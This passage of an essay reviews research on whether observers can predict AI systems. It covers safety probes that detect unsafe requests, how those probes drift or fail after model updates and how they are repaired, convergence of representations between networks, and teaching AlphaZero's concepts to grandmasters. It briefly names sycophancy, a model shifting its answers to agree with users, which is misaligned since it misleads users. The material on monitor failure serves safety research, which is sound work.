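New probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes by comparing the original and fine-tuned versions' activations on the same unlabelled text, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. This supports the optimists, since the observer only had to translate between the two versions.

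Tsatsos (2026) reports a more reassuring result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four models, then applied them to later models that developers had built from those four. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is partly because, after a 35° turn, 82% (cos 35°) of the distance between safe and unsafe requests still lies along the old direction, which can be enough to separate them.

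The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos's main test used the same collection of requests as Duan's most stable probe. Duan's other results suggest that probes for some other concepts would have done worse.

A probe can fail in use even when its AUC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model. In 11 of 18 cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases.

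This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same but the share of harmless prompts above the threshold rises from 1% to about 15%. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts solved the problem in all nine cases from the first part of the study.

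A probe trained on one model can sometimes work on an unrelated model. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used 600 ordinary sentences to find a rotation that matched one model's activations to another's, then applied the same rotation to the probes. Across six models from four families, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance accuracy on tasks such as recognising unsafe requests.

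The probes did worse at predicting sycophancy, meaning whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of one kind of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62. This was partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so a perfect probe for one model would still have been wrong about another. To predict a model, an observer needs to know about that model's own behaviour more than about the text it is reading. A probe can also mislead when the model has had no further training, as the probes that flipped during conversations did.

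### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

Alpman and Altun's probes could transfer between models because the models arrange many inputs in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this similarity increases as networks get larger, even between those that process images and those that process text. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, the concepts of future systems might be less foreign to us than Benson-Tilsen fears.

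One way to measure the similarity is to compare neighbours in a set of, say, 1,001 captioned pictures. For each picture, we list the ten others that a vision network represents as most similar to it, and the ten whose captions a language model represents as most similar to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,000, or 1%.

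In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some other measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Networks with more numbers in each layer get higher scores by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a good match. There are 144 chances with two 12-layer networks and 2,304 with two 48-layer networks.

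Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairings of pictures and captions to see what scores came up by chance. After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with network size. Networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

The correction is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the way it handles the best match between layers can make the trend in overall similarity disappear. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend differ from the others in what they compare, as well as in scale. The contrast between the two groups of measures therefore doesn't show that networks agree only about close neighbours.

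*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations don't establish that networks are converging on a single reality, or that their representations have the same content. This philosophical objection would hold even if the measurements were beyond doubt. In Carey's terms, two networks could both put *whale* near *dolphin* and still draw different inferences about whales.

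For prediction, the reason the networks agree matters most. Many of them learn from similar collections of human text and pictures, so they may agree because that material already reflects human concepts. Such agreement would tell us little about a system that learns things people don't know. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned without human games, and McGrath and colleagues still found many human chess concepts in it. But chess has fixed rules and a clear goal, which probably favour the same concepts in any strong player. The natural latents theorem guarantees that some concepts have a counterpart in a new ontology, but only while the old and new predictions agree.

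### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Even if a machine has concepts that people lack, people may be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one sequence of moves to another. For each, they looked for a direction **v** in its activations that satisfied

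**v**·**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations for the better and worse sequences. Many directions can do this, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which makes most of its entries zero. The result should be a simple pattern that is more present in the good plan than in the bad one.

They then kept a direction only if it passed two tests. Examples of it had to help another AI system improve on similar positions, which suggested that it could be taught. It also had to contain information typical of AlphaZero's games but not of human ones.

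One of the resulting concepts involves manoeuvres across the whole board. In one example, White has a strong attack against the black king, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only way to keep White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say it is hard to describe such concepts without oversimplifying them, so they taught the concepts by example.

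The grandmasters first tried to solve some positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried new positions with the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. However, only four players took part, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves, which would help with all these positions whatever the concept.

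The study shows that people can learn some concepts from a machine whose knowledge exceeds theirs. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, because the researchers discarded any that failed the teachability test. It is also compatible with Benson-Tilsen's argument. The grandmasters could learn from a few examples because they already shared much context with AlphaZero. They were also studying a finished program whose knowledge is bounded. If the system had kept changing, its concepts might have changed before the grandmasters had learned them.

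### Concepts before values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. A young child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. An adult and a child who both want to divide the juice fairly might still be unable to agree on how, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

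A person and an AI system can use the same word for different concepts. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. They propose connecting an AI system's words to images and other experience, and letting people and systems correct misunderstandings while they work together, as people do in conversation. They want talking to an AI system to work as well as talking to another person.

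Sharing human concepts would make a system easier to predict, but it wouldn't ensure that the system shared human values. A swindler understands fairness but cheats anyway, and a child who learns about volume may still want more of the juice. Sharing human concepts also conflicts with discovering new ones. Rane and colleagues accept that surprising behaviour may be desirable in a system meant to innovate, and they describe alignment as a continuing process. It is unclear whether people could keep up with such a system. If it acquired concepts faster than anyone could learn them, it would become less predictable in the areas where people most wanted its help.

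### What each side should expect

The two positions lead to different expectations about systems that learn much more than people know.

| What an observer could measure | If changed context defeats prediction | If concepts remain shared or learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Old probes after an update | They fail more often as models become more capable, and realigning them stops working | Realigning them on ordinary text continues to work |
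| Ideas whose features look unchanged | The same features lead to different behaviour | Behaviour changes little while the features stay the same |
| Similarity between networks | It falls as networks learn from their own discoveries and less from human text | It stays high, because the world favours certain concepts |
| Experts learning from a machine | They need more and more background before an example makes sense | A few well-chosen examples are usually enough |

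Both sides expect people to be able to predict results that they can check, such as a win at chess or a valid proof.

Studies of emergent misalignment and of probes can't settle how well observers can predict such a system, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples doesn't take a model far beyond human understanding. Following one system as it learned things that nobody knew would be more informative. At each checkpoint, observers would write down what they expected the system to do at the next one, and later count how often they were right. They would need to include questions about ideas that seemed not to have changed, because the most distinctive prediction of Benson-Tilsen's argument is about those ideas.

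Researchers could test this on a small scale with AlphaZero, whose checkpoints range from random play to superhuman strength. Grandmasters would study one checkpoint and predict the moves of a later one. If the pessimists are right, these predictions should get worse as AlphaZero passes human level, even in positions where probes for familiar concepts still give the same readings. The test would favour the optimists, though, because the rules and goal of chess never change.
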